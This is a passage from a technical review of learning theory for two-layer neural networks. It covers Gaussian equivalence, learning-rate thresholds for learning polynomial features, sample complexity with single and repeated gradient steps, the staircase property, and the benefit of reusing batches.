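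τ = min over κ of E[(g(t) − E_z φ(κt + z))²].

If φ and g are both erf, the average is erf(κt/√3). Choosing κ = √3 reproduces the target exactly, and τ is zero.

This argument only shows that good output weights exist. Ba and colleagues then proved that ridge regression finds weights nearly as good. For bounded activation functions, a suitably small penalty and n/d above some constant, its error is at most

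10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n).

The network therefore beats every linear model of the input if the nonlinear part of the target has variance above 10τ and n/d is large enough. When both functions are erf, the lowest error a linear model can reach is 0.040, while the network's error shrinks like d/n. When both are tanh, the network's error also provably falls below that of the best linear model. The theorem does not specify the constants C or the minimum n/d, so it does not determine how many samples this takes.

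The erf experiment used d = 1,024 and k = 2,048, about 2.1 million weights, with learning rates from 1 to √k. Large steps brought the error below the linear floor. In a similar experiment with softplus for both functions, τ is about 0.03, and the error levelled off above zero even for large steps. The bound would have been about as large as the target's whole variance, but τ was still a correct sign that one step would not be enough.

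On a random teacher of width proportional to d, the same step cannot beat the linear model when n is proportional to d, because the theorem of Camilli and colleagues applies to every training method. Such a teacher also has a linear part, and b estimates its direction. But the rest of its output barely depends on the projection onto that direction, so a nonlinear function of the projection does not help. The step can beat the linear model only when the target's linear and nonlinear parts share a direction.

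### How longer training breaks the equivalence

In an appendix, Ba and colleagues attribute failures of Gaussian equivalence to the number of steps and the learning rate. Mean-field scaling forces the first layer to move far, so the Gaussian equivalence prediction must eventually become inaccurate even with small steps.

They showed this with a ReLU network and a ReLU target, using d = 512, k = 1,024, a learning rate of 0.1 and between 2,048 and 32,768 samples, which gives between 256 and 16 weights per sample. After each step they refitted the output weights and measured how well the result matched the linear and nonlinear parts of the target. The network matched the linear part first. At around 30 steps it began to learn the nonlinear part, and from then on the Gaussian model overestimated the network's error. The linear picture therefore failed because of how long the network trained,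 even though the samples were few throughout.

### Step sizes between the two

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, filled the gap between a constant learning rate and one of order √k. After the step, unit i computes φ(wᵢ·x + ηρaᵢ b·x). Expanding this in powers of the added term gives pieces proportional to (ηaᵢ)^ℓ(b·x)^ℓ. Each aᵢ is about 1/√k, so the piece of degree ℓ, taken over all k units, has size η^ℓ k^((1−ℓ)/2) relative to the random features. It stands out from them when

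η > k^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ)).

The exponents are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching 1/2. For k = n = 1,000, ignoring constants, they correspond to the following learning rates.

| Learning rate | Highest power of b·x among the learned features |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5.6 | 1 |
| 5.6 to 10 | 2 |
| 10 to 13.3 | 3 |
| 13.3 to 15.8 | 4 |
| approaching 31.6 | grows without limit |

Moniri and colleagues proved that, in the limit, the training and test errors stay constant within each range and change only between ranges. At 1,000 units, the ranges are too narrow for this pattern to be visible.

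In the second range the network learns part of the target's quadratic component. The additional drop in test error is proportional to g₁⁴g₂², where g₂ is the size of that component. This drop is zero when g₁ = 0, because b then contains no information about u. The activation function must also have a quadratic term, so an odd function such as tanh gives no additional drop in this range.

Their simulation isolated the quadratic effect by comparing two targets, t plus noise and t + (t² − 1)/√2, which had equal linear parts and equal total variance. It used a shifted ReLU with n = 1,000, k = 500 and d = 300. The errors on both targets fell as the learning rate grew, and the two error curves separated at learning rates between n^(1/4) and n^(1/3), because only the second target had a quadratic part to learn.

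### The exact error after a large step

At order √k, all the powers matter at once, and a list of finitely many no longer describes the features. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, instead treated the new first layer as a random matrix plus one strong direction, b. As in the conditional model of Wen and colleagues, they left the projection onto b alone and replaced the rest. Let t̂ be that projection, scaled to variance one. If the output weights all start equal, each feature becomes

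A(t̂) + B(t̂)wᵢ·x + C(t̂)ξᵢ,

with wᵢ the random part of the weights and ξᵢ independent Gaussian noise. Without the gradient step, A, B and C are constants, and the formula reduces to ordinary Gaussian equivalence.

The formula shows that the network can be nonlinear in t̂ but only linear in the other directions. When the output weights all start equal, the network can use only two functions of t̂, A(t̂) and t̂B(t̂). If the target lies outside their span, some error remains at a fixed learning rate, no matter how much data is used. Random starting weights help because each additional starting value adds two more functions.

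In simulations with d = 2,000, the predicted errors agreed well with those of tanh networks after a real gradient step, on tanh and sine targets. For the target sin t, the best linear model has an error of 0.064, and networks trained this way had lower errors. However, Cui and colleagues used the replica method and ignored possible structure in the leftover part of the update.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) proves the formula for odd activation functions and bounded targets with g₁ ≠ 0. The proof needs a batch of order at least d^(1+δ) for the gradient step, for some δ > 0, which is slightly more than proportional to d. With that much data, the noise in b vanishes and the learned direction is u itself. When the batch is only proportional to d, the paper finds that the leftover part does have structure, so the formula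 is an approximation. The ridge regression can still use n proportional to d, and the total number of samples stays far below the number of weights.

### Targets without a linear part

All these gains depend on g₁. For the target t³ − 3t, whose linear part is zero, b is only noise. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) worked out how large the batch for a single step has to be in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*. A batch of order d is necessary and sufficient to find one direction through the linear part. Finding several directions takes at least order d². If the target's lowest Hermite degree along a direction is ℓ, the step needs about d^ℓ samples, and with a smaller power of d it does no better than random features.

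Single steps are inefficient in this respect. The table compares training methods for t³ − 3t (ℓ = 3) at d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Training method | Growth | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| One step on one large batch | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Many steps, each on one new example | d² | 1,000,000 |
| The same with a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 31,600 |
| Gradient descent that reuses its batch | d | 1,000 |

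A batch of size d³ is no better than what a fixed kernel needs. The smoothed method matches a known lower bound for methods that use the labels only through their correlation with functions of the input, a large family that includes ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The bottom row falls below this bound.

Taking several steps helps even when each step uses a new batch of on the order of d samples. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are coordinates of the input. The first step finds the direction x₁. For fixed x₁, the product x₁x₂ is a linear function of x₂ with slope x₁, so the next step can find x₂. Theorists call this the staircase property. The target x₁ + x₂x₃ lacks it. The product x₂x₃ has no linear part even when x₁ is fixed, so no fixed number of such steps finds x₂ or x₃.

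Dandi and colleagues compared the targets x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂x₃ after a single gradient step, with d = 256. The step greatly reduced the error on x₁ + x₁x₂, although the weights had aligned only with x₁, because a feature that multiplies a nonlinear function of x₁ by a linear function of the other inputs is enough to fit x₁x₂. The network did no better than random features on x₁ + x₂x₃.

### Using the same batch twice

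*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) showed that two steps on the same examples can overcome these limits for a much broader class of targets. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) extended the result from narrow networks to widths proportional to d, with formulas that show the mechanism.

After one step, the units respond to b·x, where b is the average of yx over the batch. If x is itself one of the n training examples, with label y, then b contains the term yx/n. Since |x|² is about d, this term contributes

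y|x|²/n ≈ (d/n)y

to b·x. The unit's input therefore contains a trace of the example's own label. For a fresh example there is no such trace.

The gradient at the next step depends on φ′, which is a nonlinear function of the unit's input. It therefore contains averages of the form

b_q = (1/n) Σ y(b·x)^q x

for different powers q. With a reused batch, b_2 includes the average of (d/n)²y³x. The label y = t³ − 3t is uncorrelated with t, but its cube is not, because E[ty³] = 324. The overlap u·b_2 therefore tends to 324(d/n)², which is not zero, and the second step finds the direction that the first one missed. With a fresh batch, b·x is unrelated to the label, and the limit is zero for every q.

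For an even target such as t² − 1, the limit is still zero with a reused batch, because every power of the label is an even function of t and so is uncorrelated with t. The 2024 paper on reused batches likewise lists symmetric targets among the exceptions that remain hard.

The two steps also have to be large enough. If the learning rates are of order k^α₁ and k^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the vector b_q affects the weights only if

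q ≤ α₂/(1/2 − α₁).

If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, no new direction appears, and two steps on the same batch amount to one step with the sum of the learning rates. For t³ − 3t the condition must hold with q = 2.

Moniri and Hassani tested this with a tanh network with d = 14,000, k = 20,000 and n = 40,000, or 7,000 weights per sample. They chose α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, which just allows q = 2. After two steps on the same batch, two singular values stood out, and the second one's singular vector aligned with the target direction. There was no such alignment when each step used a fresh batch.

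Their theorems cover the spectrum of the weights and the alignment with the target, but not the test error. They assume output weights that stay fixed during both steps, polynomial activations and targets, and, in place of the squared error, a loss that rewards correlation between outputs and labels.

### Training for many steps

For networks of width proportional to d, the theorems above cover one or two large steps, or any fixed number of small ones, with the output weights trained separately. Full gradient descent is easier to analyse when the width stays fixed. For a class of shallow networks of fixed width, with n proportional to d and a target that depends on a fixed number of directions, *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* derives a threshold value of n/d above which gradient descent learns the hidden directions. This threshold can be compared with one from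 earlier work, below which a class of efficient algorithms fails.

In this analysis, training has two phases. Gradient descent first passes through regions where the gradient is large, and the weights gain components in the directions these gradients span. Then the gradient shrinks, and the weights move mainly along directions in which the training error curves downwards.
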